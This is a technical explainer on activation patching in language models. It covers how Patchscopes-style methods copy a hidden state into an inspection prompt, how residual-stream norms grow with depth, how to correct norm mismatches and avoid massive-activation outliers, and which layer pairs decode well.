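# Choosing layers and correcting norms when patching a language model's hidden states into another prompt

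## How a hidden state is moved from one prompt to another

A large language model produces text by passing vectors of numbers through a stack of layers. To learn what information those vectors carry, interpretability researchers can copy a vector from one run of the model into a second run whose prompt asks for a description, then read the text the model generates. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) published this technique in *Patchscopes* at about the same time as Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) did in *SelfIE*. The technique needs no training and works on any model whose internals the user can access. The quality of the description depends on which layer the vector comes from, which layer it enters, and whether its size and direction suit the layer that receives it.

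### Layers, hidden states and the residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, called an embedding. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer contains an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The attention module brings in information from other token positions. In models that generate text, it uses only earlier positions, so a token's vector never depends on later tokens. The MLP works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an unembedding matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, which is used to choose the next token.

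Both modules add their outputs to the vector rather than overwriting it, so each token position has a running total that every layer adds to. This total is called the residual stream, an idea that a Bau Lab course page traces to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). A hidden state is the value of the total at one position after one layer. For example, the hidden state of the fifth token after layer 10 is that token's embedding plus the outputs of the twenty modules in the first ten layers.

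In most current models each module receives a normalised copy of the stream and adds its output to the stream itself, which stays unnormalised. This is the pre-norm block:

$$h' = h + F(\mathrm{Norm}(h))$$

The vector $h$ is the state before the module, $F$ is the attention module or the MLP, and Norm brings its input to a standard size. The common variant, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. A full layer $l$ applies the formula twice, as *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) spells out for token position $i$:

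$$a_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\le i}^{(l-1)})\big), \qquad h_i^{(l)} = a_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(a_i^{(l)})\big)$$

The subscript $\le i$ marks the backward look: attention draws on the states at position $i$ and at all earlier positions.

The original transformer instead normalised after each addition, $y = \mathrm{Norm}(F(x) + x)$, which reset the size of the stream every time. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes pre-norm as the current standard, with one extra normalisation after the final layer. Nothing in a pre-norm model resets the stream before that last step, and hidden states tend to get longer with depth, exponentially so in the comparison in *Peri-LN* (2025). Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 also normalise each module's output, according to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025), so their hidden states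 may not grow in the same way.

### One transplant, step by step

Caciularu and Ghandeharioun (2024), in a blog post also titled *Patchscopes*, give a small example. The source prompt begins "Patchscopes is robust. It helps interpret", and the aim is to find out what the model's hidden state for "It" represents after four layers, so layer 4 is the source layer. The second prompt, the inspection prompt, is "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?". A model that continues the pattern will repeat whatever takes the place of the question mark. The question mark is the placeholder, the token whose hidden state is replaced with the one taken from "It".

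1. Run the source prompt and store the hidden state at the chosen position and source layer. The vector to store is the raw output of the layer, before the next layer normalises its copy.
2. Run the inspection prompt up to the target layer, the layer at which the stored vector will go in. So far this is an ordinary run, and the placeholder has a hidden state of its own.
3. Replace the placeholder's hidden state at the target layer with the stored vector. The model's weights and the states at all other positions stay as they are.
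4. Let the remaining layers run. From the next layer on, the attention modules find the imported state at the placeholder's position and pass information from it to later positions.
5. Generate text in the usual way.

In the example, the model generates "Patchscopes", so after four layers the state at "It" already contains enough information to recover what the pronoun refers to.

The code for step 5 depends on whether the program reuses intermediate results between tokens. A model generates one token at a time, and a program that recomputes the whole prompt for each new token must repeat the replacement on every pass, as Chen and colleagues do, or the placeholder's original state will return. A program that keeps the attention modules' intermediate results from the first pass needs only one replacement, because the stored results for layers above the target layer were already computed from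 the imported state. Switching off random sampling also helps. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token, so that any change in the output must come from the patch.

Papers differ in how they number layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues count from 1, while Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) count from 0 in *Activation Oracles*, so their "layer 1" is the second layer. Mismatched layers can produce a result that looks like a finding. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports patches from runs with correct answers into runs with incorrect ones. For one model, StableLM-2, the code accessed the layers by a different path, and the source index no longer matched the receiving layer. The code put nearly final states into every layer, and the patch seemed to restore the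 correct answer at all of them, by more than the nominal maximum. A simple check is to copy a state back into the same position and layer of the same prompt, which should leave the output unchanged.

### The Patchscopes notation

Ghandeharioun and colleagues describe every such operation with two sets of symbols. The hidden state to be studied has four coordinates: a source prompt $S$, a position $i$, a model $\mathcal{M}$ and a source layer $\ell$. The inspection has five, $(T, i^*, f, \mathcal{M}^*, \ell^*)$: the inspection prompt, the placeholder's position in it, a mapping function, the model that runs the inspection prompt, and the target layer. The transplant itself is one assignment:

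$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell})$$

In the simplest case, the two models are the same and $f$ is the identity, so the vector is inserted unchanged. A different $f$ can rescale the vector, or translate it for a second model whose vectors have a different length or encode information differently. Patching is same-layer when $\ell^* = \ell$ and cross-layer otherwise.

The logit lens, an older technique, is a special case of this kind of patching. It applies the unembedding directly to a hidden state from the middle of the model, as though the state had come from the last layer. In the notation, $\ell^* = L^*$, the last layer, and $f$ is the identity. No layers remain to process the vector, so the wording of the inspection prompt has no effect, and the result is a ranking of candidate next tokens. With an earlier target layer, the model can use the remaining layers to turn the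 vector into an answer or a sentence.

The term "target prompt" means different things in different papers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues use it for the inspection prompt. Karvonen and colleagues use it for the text the vectors come from, and call the inspection prompt the "oracle prompt". The term "inspection prompt" comes from *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024), an interactive explainer of the method.

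### What a decoding can show

Suppose the source text mentions the United States, the stored state comes from the token "States", the inspection prompt is "The largest city in x", and the model answers "New York City". The state may already have encoded the city's name, or it may have encoded only the country, and the layers above the target layer then retrieved the city as they would for a typed "United States". Patching alone doesn't show which happened. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore limit their claim to what "can be decoded from the patched representation via the post-patching computation", and they add that an attribute decoded this way need not be explicitly encoded in the state.

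The second run contains no tokens from the source prompt, so any information from that text in the answer must have come through the one patched vector. This is an advantage over watching the model finish the original sentence, where it can still use the rest of the source text.

The answer can still come from the model's own knowledge. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for facts in six categories, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The model averaged 0.64 when given the source text and question as ordinary text, without patching, while Patchscopes averaged 0.38. A correct answer on such a task is therefore little evidence about the model's internals, beyond showing that the state identified its subject. The goal is a faithful decoding, a description whose content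 comes from the patched state rather than from the inspection prompt or the model's guesses.

Failing to extract an attribute from a hidden state is no more conclusive than succeeding. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that the state may still contain the information in a form that the remaining layers cannot easily use.

### Four ways in which a moved state can be out of place

The layers above the target layer learned to process states produced by the layers below them. An imported state can differ from those states in four ways.

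- Its length can be wrong, since each layer has a native norm (the typical L2 norm, or length, of the model's own hidden states there) and a vector from elsewhere may be many times longer or shorter.
- Its direction or distribution can be wrong, because different layers may represent the same feature differently, a problem that *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) calls "representational drift".
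- It can come from the wrong stage of processing, since states in late layers seem to shift from the meaning of the input towards the prediction of the next token.
- Remains of the placeholder can leak into the description from the layers below the target layer, which is placeholder contamination: with states of "Paris Hilton" from layer 7 onwards, Vicuna 13B began to explain that "x" stands for a variable.

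The replacement changes the placeholder's state only from the target layer up. Below that layer, the original "x" remains and can contaminate later tokens, which can attend to it. If the placeholder is the last token of the prompt, the first generated token avoids this contamination because the model computes it at the placeholder's own position, but later generated tokens can still attend to the original "x".

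Patching a state into the same layer of the same model largely avoids a mismatch in length or direction, but if the state comes from a late layer, the placeholder's own hidden states remain in the many layers below it. Patching that state into an early layer instead removes most of the placeholder's states and leaves the model more layers to process the patched one, but the early layer then gets a vector it would never normally receive.

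### The choices that fall to the user

Published set-ups make these choices quite differently. The last row of the table covers a related method, in which Karvonen and colleagues fine-tune a model to answer questions about inserted vectors. The other set-ups use the model without fine-tuning it.

| Set-up | Inspection prompt | Placeholder | Target layer | How the vector enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
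| Ghandeharioun and colleagues, next-token prediction | Examples of repeated tokens | Final token | Same as source layer | Replaces the state |
| Ghandeharioun and colleagues, attributes | A relation, e.g. "The largest city in x" | Final token | Every layer in turn | Replaces the state |
| Chen and colleagues | A request to summarise a message | Five copies of one token | Layer 3 | Replaces all five states |
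| Karvonen and colleagues | Source layer number, then a question | One "?" per vector | Second layer | Added to the state after rescaling |

The user first chooses a token position and a source layer in the source prompt, both of which affect the result. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used hidden states from the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B and obtained descriptions of a country in the United Kingdom from layers 1 and 2, a title from layer 4, and Diana herself from layer 6. The user can also move the difference between two hidden states, or an SAE decoder vector, which is the direction that a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to rebuild hidden states from a few active features at a time) assigns to one learned feature. Such vectors have no native place in the residual stream, and their length is more or less arbitrary.

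The next step is to choose the inspection prompt and the position of its placeholder. A repetition prompt produces a word, a relation prompt produces one attribute, and an open request produces a sentence, with more room for invented content. Hussein and colleagues advise placing the placeholder late in the prompt to limit contamination. For the target layer, they suggest starting with the same layer as the source and trying earlier ones when the aim is open-ended text. They present this as a rule of thumb and expect that complicated prompts may require many trials.

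The user must also choose how to insert the vector. It can replace the placeholder's state or be added to it. The user can keep the vector's original length or apply norm matching, which rescales it to the native norm of the target layer, and can also multiply it by a further factor, the injection scale. An adapter, a small learned function that acts on the vector while the language model stays frozen, can change the vector's direction as well. There is no standard recipe, even for the trained systems. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes injecting vectors from several layers and positions at once, and doing so more strongly than norm matching would.

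Last, the user needs a rule for what counts as a success, which should be chosen before looking at any output. In their attribute experiments, Ghandeharioun and colleagues counted a state as decoded if the right answer appeared within 20 generated tokens for at least one target layer. This is a sensible test of whether the information is recoverable at all, but it overstates how well a single pair of layers chosen in advance will work. When there are few possible answers, making dozens of attempts also makes it more likely that the right one will appear by chance.

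## How hidden-state norms grow with depth and what a wrong norm does

In most language models, hidden states from late layers have norms several times larger than those from early layers. Moving a state between early and late layers therefore creates a norm mismatch. The size of the mismatch depends on the model, and its effect follows from how pre-norm blocks use the residual stream.

### The growth in GPT-2 XL

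The usual reference point is a 2023 measurement on GPT-2 XL, an older model with 48 layers and 1,600-dimensional hidden states. Two researchers ran dozens of short texts through the model and recorded the L2 norm of the residual stream at every layer. They excluded the first token position, which behaves differently. At the other positions, the norm grew roughly exponentially, by about 4.5% per layer on average between layers 5 and 41.

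Growth of 4.5% per layer compounds quickly. There are 37 steps from layer 3 to layer 40:

$$1.045^{37} \approx 5.1$$

A state from layer 40 patched unchanged into layer 3 is therefore about five times as long as the states that normally occur there, and a state from layer 3 patched unchanged into layer 40 is about a fifth as long as the states there. The true factor is probably somewhat larger than 5.1, because layer 3 lies slightly outside the range where the 4.5% rate held, and norms grew faster in the first few layers.

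The researchers repeated the measurement on other models of the time. In most, the norm grew exponentially over long stretches of layers, but in GPT-2 small it grew faster than exponentially, and in some EleutherAI models it fell in later layers. The 4.5% figure is for GPT-2 XL and can't be assumed for other models.

### Measurements on newer models

More recent work confirms that norms grow with depth, but the reported rates differ widely. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, measured the growth in three models while testing a mathematical description of how states change with depth. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of how models do arithmetic, reports growth in three other models over five layers, not including the final ones.

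| Model | Growth in norm | Layers covered | Factor per layer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | about 4.9× | 5 to 41 | 1.045 | 2023 measurement |
| GPT-2 small | 4.3× | Range analysed | 1.111 | Dhor and Chen |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.5× | Range analysed | 1.077 | Dhor and Chen |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 4.4× | Range analysed | 1.326 | Dhor and Chen |
| GPT-J | 3.1× | Five layers | – | *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* |
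| Llama | 8.8× | Five layers | – | *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* |
| Pythia | 3.7× | Five layers | – | *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* |

The rows cover different ranges of layers, so they can't be used to rank the models. At 1.326 per layer, Qwen3 8B's norm would reach 4.4 times its starting value in just over five layers and more than 20,000 times over all 36, so that rate can only describe a short stretch of the model. Extrapolating from a local rate to a distant pair of layers could therefore give a badly wrong correction, and it is safer to measure the norm at both layers directly.

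Absolute norms also differ between models. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* found that the mean norm in GPT-J and Pythia was between 4.8 and 20.1 times the norm in Llama at each layer it examined. A state moved from one model to another can be badly out of scale even if the two layers are at the same relative depth.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable per-layer growth rate for the open models of 2026, such as Qwen3.6 or Gemma 4. Anyone who patches a current open model has to measure the rate themselves, which requires little more than a few forward passes. Outsiders cannot do this for proprietary models because they cannot read the hidden states.

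### Why the norm grows

Some of the growth comes simply from adding vectors. If every layer adds an independent random vector of length 1, the squared lengths add up, and the norm after $L$ layers is about $\sqrt{L}$. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) sets out this calculation, and *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives a variance that rises linearly with the number of pre-norm layers. For entries with mean zero, the variance is the squared norm divided by the vector's width, so this result also implies that the norm grows as the square root of depth. Under this simple model, the norm would grow by a factor of about 3.7 between layers 3 and 40, not far below the 5.1 for GPT-2 XL.

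Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, are often cited for exponential growth. Their abstract does describe the variance as growing exponentially, but their formal result is weaker. It places the growth somewhere between linear and exponential:

$$\sigma^2_{x_\ell} = \sigma^2_{x_1}\,\Theta\Big(\prod_{k=1}^{\ell-1}\Big(1+\frac{1}{\sigma_{x_k}}\Big)\Big), \qquad \Theta(L) \le \sigma^2_{x_L} \le \Theta(\exp(L))$$

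Here $\sigma_{x_k}$ is the standard deviation of the entries at the input to layer $k$, and $\Theta$ means "up to constant factors". If the product is read as an exact recursion, each layer adds $\sigma$ to $\sigma^2$, which raises $\sigma$ by about 0.5, so the norm would grow linearly with depth. The derivation assumes that states and weights are independent and normally distributed, which may not hold in trained models. Sun and colleagues measured the variance in a small Llama-style model with 130 million parameters, which they trained for 10,000 steps.

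For exponential growth to continue, each module's output must get longer with depth even though its input always arrives at a standard size. The researchers who measured GPT-2 XL considered whether later layers have larger weights, or whether some property of the input that survives normalisation, such as the number of features present, leads to longer outputs. They found evidence for larger weights. The matrices that carry information through the attention heads grew at about the same rate as the attention outputs. When the researchers fed random vectors of a fixed size to the MLPs, the outputs from layers 30 to 43 also grew at about 4.5% per layer. However, none of the individual MLP weight matrices grew at that rate, and the researchers said they did not fully understand the mechanism.

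They were also unsure why training would favour such growth. Their preferred explanation was that a module receives only a normalised copy of the stream, which makes it hard to compute how much of an old vector to subtract. Making new vectors slightly longer would be easier, and would shrink the old ones in relative terms. *Learning in Compact Spaces* makes a similar quantitative argument. To overwrite the sum of $L$ unit vectors, the next layer needs an output of length about $\sqrt{L}$. The paper conjectures that the learned gain in the normalisation step provides the extra length, since training penalises large weights elsewhere.

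A follow-up experiment on GPT-2 XL fits this account. Each module received only the outputs of the last $k$ modules instead of the whole stream. The model's loss fell most steeply as $k$ rose from 10 to 25 and then approached its normal value, so outputs from much earlier modules seem to matter less. The experiment overstates this somewhat, because even a small $k$ covers everything the early layers normally receive.

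Norm growth also depends on the direction of the updates. The growth observed in GPT-2 XL is much larger than it would be if module outputs were at right angles to the stream, so the outputs must point partly along it. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) proposes an architecture that removes this parallel component, on the grounds that it mainly lengthens the vector without turning it. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) found that correlated updates largely explain why states at different depths are so similar in the sixteen models they studied. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports that the variance of MLP outputs increases faster with depth than that of attention outputs, though both grow only moderately compared with the stream.

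Researchers disagree about whether the growth is harmful. Sun and colleagues blame it for the weak contribution of deep layers and propose dividing the normalised input of layer $\ell$ by $\sqrt{\ell}$. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that this change did not discernibly improve how much models use their depth. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that widening the residual stream works better than damping it in models of up to 512 layers. This debate is about training and does not affect patching an existing model, whose norms are already fixed.

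### What the scale of an inserted vector changes

Let $h$ be a state with the native norm of the target layer, and suppose that the user replaces the placeholder's state with $s\,h$, where $s$ is a positive number. The root mean square by which RMSNorm divides is also $s$ times larger, so the scale cancels:

$$\mathrm{Norm}(s\,h) = \mathrm{Norm}(h)$$

The first attention module above the target layer therefore computes the same query, key and value at the placeholder's position for every $s$. Later tokens that attend to the placeholder in this layer also receive the same information, even if the vector is five times too long.

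The scale starts to matter when the module's output $u$ is added to the stream. The result is $s\,h + u$, and $u$ has a length that suits the target layer's native norm, whatever the value of $s$. The angle $\theta$ by which the update turns the inserted vector is given by

$$\tan\theta = \frac{\lVert u_\perp\rVert}{s\,\lVert h\rVert + u_\parallel}$$

where $u_\perp$ is the part of the update at right angles to $h$ and $u_\parallel$ is the signed length of the part along it. Take a native norm of 1 and a perpendicular update of length 0.3. An update of this size lengthens a vector of norm 1 by a factor of $\sqrt{1.09} \approx 1.044$, close to the growth per layer in GPT-2 XL. The last column of the table shows the total turn after twenty such updates, all at right angles to $h$ and to one another.

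| Norm of the inserted vector | Turn after one update | Turn after twenty updates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (late state in an early layer) | 3° | 15° |
| 1 (native norm) | 17° | 53° |
| 0.2 (early state in a late layer) | 56° | 82° |

Every module works from the direction of the stream, so these angles show how much of the normal processing takes effect. A vector that is too long turns so little that the layers above the target keep receiving nearly the same input. If the vector is too short, the updates soon outweigh it.

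These are toy figures. Only the first update is strictly independent of $s$. After that, the stream's direction depends on $s$, and so do the outputs that later modules compute from it. Updates in real models are also partly parallel to the stream, so growth of 4.5% goes with a turn smaller than 17°. Still, the angles are realistic. Sun and colleagues measured the angle between states at different layers and found that nearly half of the layers in Qwen3 8B were less than 36° from the layer before (0.2 on their scale, where 1 means 180°).

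As $s$ becomes very large, updates barely change the vector's direction, so every layer above the target receives essentially $\mathrm{Norm}(h)$. If the placeholder is the last token of the inspection prompt, these layers contribute nothing to the first generated token, which is the one the logit lens would read from $h$. As $s$ approaches zero, $h$ disappears from the stream after the first addition, but some of its information survives in $u$, because the attention module computed $u$ from $\mathrm{Norm}(h)$, which doesn't shrink with $s$.

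Even without patching, deep layers make updates that are small compared with the residual stream. Sun and colleagues found that the deep blocks of Llama 2 7B pass a state through almost unchanged. Removing any single deep layer from Qwen3, Llama 2 or DeepSeek models often made little difference to their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. If the patched vector is too long, the early layers can also barely alter the state at the placeholder, which defeats much of the purpose of choosing an early target layer. The section on correcting a misplaced state covers the evidence on how strongly the generated descriptions depend on scale, along with the remedies.

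### Where the calculation has to change

In GPT-J and Pythia, attention and the MLP run in parallel on the same input, so both receive the unscaled direction in the first layer after insertion. In Llama, the MLP runs after attention and receives a state that depends on $s$.

The cancellation also fails for very short vectors. Implementations add a small constant, usually $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-6}$, to the mean square before taking the root, to avoid dividing by zero. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) reports a norm of 0.14 for the embedding of the start-of-text token in Mistral 7B. With 4,096 entries, the mean square is about $5 \times 10^{-6}$, so the constant is not negligible. An even shorter vector would be noticeably smaller than normal when it enters the first module.

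Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 also normalise module outputs, but $s$ still cancels at the module's input, and updates still change the direction of a long vector only slightly. The extra normalisation does change the length of the updates and how the native norm develops with depth, which may explain the modest 1.5-fold growth in Gemma 2 2B. The calculation does not hold for the original transformer, which normalises only after each addition, because the module receives $s\,h$ directly.

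Gemma models also multiply each token embedding by the square root of the vector width before the first layer. For Gemma 2 2B, with a width of 2,304, the factor is 48. A vector taken straight from the embedding matrix is 48 times too short for the start of the residual stream, so the user has to multiply it by that factor first.

Adding a vector to the placeholder's state instead of replacing it makes the scale matter from the first module onward. That module receives $\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\text{placeholder}} + s\,v)$, where $v$ is the inserted vector and $s$ is its scale. If both vectors have norm 1 and are at right angles, the sum lies 11° from the placeholder's direction when $s = 0.2$, 45° when $s = 1$ and 79° when $s = 5$. A vector that is too short therefore barely changes the first module's input.

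### Massive activations

In most models, a few hidden states have norms so large that they would distort a simple average. These norms come from massive activations, single entries of the vector that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical ones. A common definition requires an absolute value above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026), which quotes this definition from earlier work, notes that the thresholds do not suit smaller models, where the same pattern appears at lower values.

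The large entries usually occur at the first token of the text and change little from one input to another. Attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to attend to still has to put its weight somewhere, typically on the first token. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), which studied Llama and Qwen models, reports that the massive activations appear only in intermediate layers and in a small number of entries, which spike together. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces their emergence to one layer, where the MLP produces the spike and the normalisation before the MLP regulates the spike's size.

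In Llama 3.2 3B, the norm at the first position does not grow steadily with depth. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* reports a norm of 1.13 for the embedding, 20 after the first layer, about 594 from layer 5 to layer 20, and 248 at layer 27. These values were identical across eight prompts because the first token cannot attend to later tokens. In the middle of the network, the first token's norm is about 14 times the norm at ordinary positions, and the ratio is similar in Mistral 7B. The contrast can be much sharper in early layers. Gahtan and colleagues report a 310-fold spike at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B and an 11-fold spike at layer 7 of Gemma 3 12B.

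Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, and the first token's state has norm 310 while the other 99 have norm 1. The mean norm is 4.1 and the median is 1. Using the mean as the native norm would make every inserted vector about four times too long.

For the same reason, the first token is a poor choice for either the source or the target position of a patch. Its state in the source prompt contains little information about the text, and replacing its state in the inspection prompt could remove an attention sink that the model depends on. McClendon and colleagues cite evidence that removing a model's massive activations can reduce its quality.

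Excluding position 0 does not always catch every outlier. McClendon and colleagues found that the sink was sometimes at a different position, and that the entries involved varied with the random seed used in training. Three versions of Pythia 410M had none of their top three entries in common. A list of outlier positions or entries from one model therefore does not reliably carry over to another. The pattern also depends on architecture. In models that combine ordinary and linear attention, *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes isolated spikes just before the ordinary attention layers and plateaus through the linear layers between them.

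### Measuring native norms

The norms of ordinary tokens vary much less. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that norms were tightly concentrated in seven Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, using 40 prompts per model. One median per layer is therefore a reasonable summary, and a modest amount of text should be enough to estimate it.

1. Run the model on a few hundred varied passages, in the format that the inspection prompt will use. A chat model needs its usual chat formatting.
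2. Store the residual stream after every layer, at exactly the point in the code where the patch will go in.
3. Discard the first position, padding and special tokens. With padding on the left, the first real token is not at index 0, so use the attention mask to find it.
4. Convert the vectors to 32-bit numbers before computing their norms. In the 16-bit float16 format, the largest possible value is 65,504, and squaring any entry above 256 exceeds it.
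5. List the positions with the longest vectors in each layer, to find any remaining sinks, and exclude those too.
6. Take the median norm for each layer, along with the quartiles. If the quartiles are far apart, some kind of outlier is probably still in the sample.

When a state moves between layers, the expected mismatch is the source layer's median norm divided by the target layer's. For a vector with no native layer, such as an SAE decoder vector, the vector's norm replaces the source layer's median.

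Numerical precision can also matter for measurements other than norms. *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026) lists Qwen3.6 27B and two Gemma 4 models among those with massive activations. For these models, it had to run the forward pass itself in 32-bit precision because the 16-bit bfloat16 format produced false zeros when measuring the residual stream's weakest directions. A median norm is far less sensitive to precision, but someone who later fits a map between layers may run into the same problem.

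The most common extraction error is to read the wrong vector. Many libraries return one more hidden state than the model has layers because entry 0 holds the embeddings, so the output of `layers[10]` is entry 11. Being one layer off changes the expected norm by only 4.5% in GPT-2 XL, but at the local rate of change in Qwen3 8B, it would change the norm by about a third.

Capturing a module's normalised input instead of the residual stream is an easier mistake to spot, because the norms then hardly grow with depth. They stay near the square root of the vector width, apart from the effect of the learned weights.

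The last entry needs a separate check because some libraries return it after the final normalisation. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) documents this in Qwen3 1.7B, which has 28 layers. The entry stored as "layer 28" was the normalised state, while hooks (functions that intercept a layer's output as the model runs) gave the state before normalisation. Rescaling the stored vector would not recover the original, because the final normalisation also multiplies each component by its own learned weight, which changes the vector's direction. Multiplying the last entry by the unembedding matrix shows which version a library returns. If the result matches the model's output scores, the entry is already normalised, and the true output of the last layer has to come from a hook.

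## Which pairs of layers decode well

A model with 32 layers has 1,024 combinations of source and target layer, and a mismatch in norm is only one reason some of them fail. A same-layer sweep tests only the 32 pairs in which the source and target layers match. It takes little compute, but both layers change together, so a drop in quality at layer 20 could come from the state itself or from the layer where it enters the inspection prompt. Distinguishing these causes requires a sweep that holds one layer fixed. The most detailed sweeps date from 2024 and use models released between 2021 and 2023.

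### Reading the model's next token

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested how early in the network a hidden state determines the model's next-token prediction. They used LLaMA 2 13B, Vicuna 13B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 12B, with 2,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of training text. They cut each passage at a random point and patched a hidden state from it into a repetition prompt at the same layer. They counted a decoding as correct if its top-ranked token matched the model's top prediction for the original passage.

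From about layer 10 upwards, the repetition prompt beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens in all four models, with a gain of up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. Below layer 10, all three methods did badly, and the tuned lens was slightly ahead. The tuned lens, which learns a linear map from each layer to the last, needed 10,000 further passages for training, while the repetition prompt needed none.

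The test's design guarantees part of this success. When a state from the last layer is patched into the last layer, no layers remain between the patch and the unembedding, so the output must match the original prediction. Accuracy must therefore approach 100% near the last layer, and the gain in the middle layers is more informative.

The repetition examples in the prompt matter, but the choice of tokens in them hardly does. In LLaMA 2 13B, five random sets of examples gave similar results. Replacing the examples with padding, so that the placeholder stood alone, lowered accuracy overall.

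Late same-layer patches also work on somewhat newer models for recovering an answer the model is about to give. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* takes states from a run in which the model reasons step by step and patches them into the last position of a prompt that asks only for the answer. It does this at layers 27, 29 and 31 in LLaMA 3.1 8B, and at layers 23, 25 and 27 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Some of these states produce the correct answer even though the original chain of reasoning ended in a wrong one. The study used only three layers per model to save computing time, so it doesn't show that earlier layers would do worse.

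### Entity descriptions and the "Paris Hilton" problem

The results differ when the model has to write a description. In a second same-layer test, Ghandeharioun and colleagues patched the hidden state at the last token of an entity's name into a prompt that began "Syria: Country in the Middle East, Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor" and ended with the placeholder "x". They tested the 200 most popular and 200 least popular entities from a question-answering dataset, and used RougeL, a measure of word overlap, to compare each description with the one on Wikipedia.

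In the Vicuna models, the scores rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell. Rare entities scored much lower than popular ones. The test covered only the first ten layers, a quarter of Vicuna 13B's layers, so it did not measure how well states from the middle or the top of the model decode.

The rise occurs because the last token of a name takes in information from the tokens before it in the first layers. Given the state at the end of "Paris Hilton" from layer 1, Vicuna 13B described a type of pasta, apparently because it completed "ton" to something like "rigatoni". With states from layers 2 to 4 it described the hotel company, and with those from layers 5 and 6 a "socialite and television personality".

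At layer 7 the description became "Placeholder for a variable or concept", and at layer 10 "x is a placeholder". The model was now describing the letter "x", an error called placeholder contamination. The hidden state probably still encoded Paris Hilton at layer 7, as it had at layer 6.

The published examples for Vicuna 13B show that the effect sets in at different layers for different names:

| Name | First correct description | First contaminated description |
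|---|---|---|
| Paris Hilton | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
| Dwayne Johnson | Layer 3 | Layer 7 |
| James Bond | Layer 2 | Layer 10 |
| Queen Victoria | Layer 3 | None up to layer 10 |

The description of "James Bond" at layer 10 is a "variable representing the number of the film in the James Bond series", so the imported state and the placeholder can evidently both contribute to one sentence. None of the published examples for Pythia 12B shows contamination, although several also run to layer 10.

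Ghandeharioun and colleagues present contamination as a possible cause of the falling scores but did not measure how often it occurs. The examples make contamination a good explanation for the fall in Vicuna. The competing explanation, that states drift towards predicting the next token, would have to apply as early as layer 7 of 40 and wouldn't account for descriptions of variables.

### How the placeholder gets into the answer

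An attention module computes a key and a value for every position. For a later token, it compares that token's query with the keys of earlier positions to compute a weight for each one, then takes the weighted sum of their values. Each layer computes its keys and values from the residual stream at the start of that layer.

Suppose the patch replaces the output of layer 7 at the placeholder token "x" in a 40-layer model. Layers 8 to 40 compute that position's keys and values from the imported state, but layers 1 to 7 have already computed theirs from "x", and the patch doesn't change them. Any later token that attends to this position therefore uses keys and values from "x" in seven layers and from the imported state in 33. In a same-layer sweep, each step up adds one more layer computed from "x", so the risk of contamination grows even if the imported states are equally good.

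The effect of contamination depends on where the placeholder is in the prompt. A placeholder at the end can't contaminate the first generated token. The token-identity test needs only that token, so contamination can't affect its result at any layer.

The entity prompt also ends with its placeholder, but there the protected token is usually wasted, because the examples have the form "name: description" and the first token Vicuna generates is often just a colon. The model then writes the description at later positions, which can all attend to the old keys and values.

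The original placeholder can affect the answer more when it is in the middle of the prompt. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used prompts such as "The color of x is green or purple?". The tokens after "x" pass through the lower layers before the patch takes effect, and they can pick up information from "x" there. The patch changes only the placeholder's position, so these tokens keep that information, which can affect even the first word of the answer.

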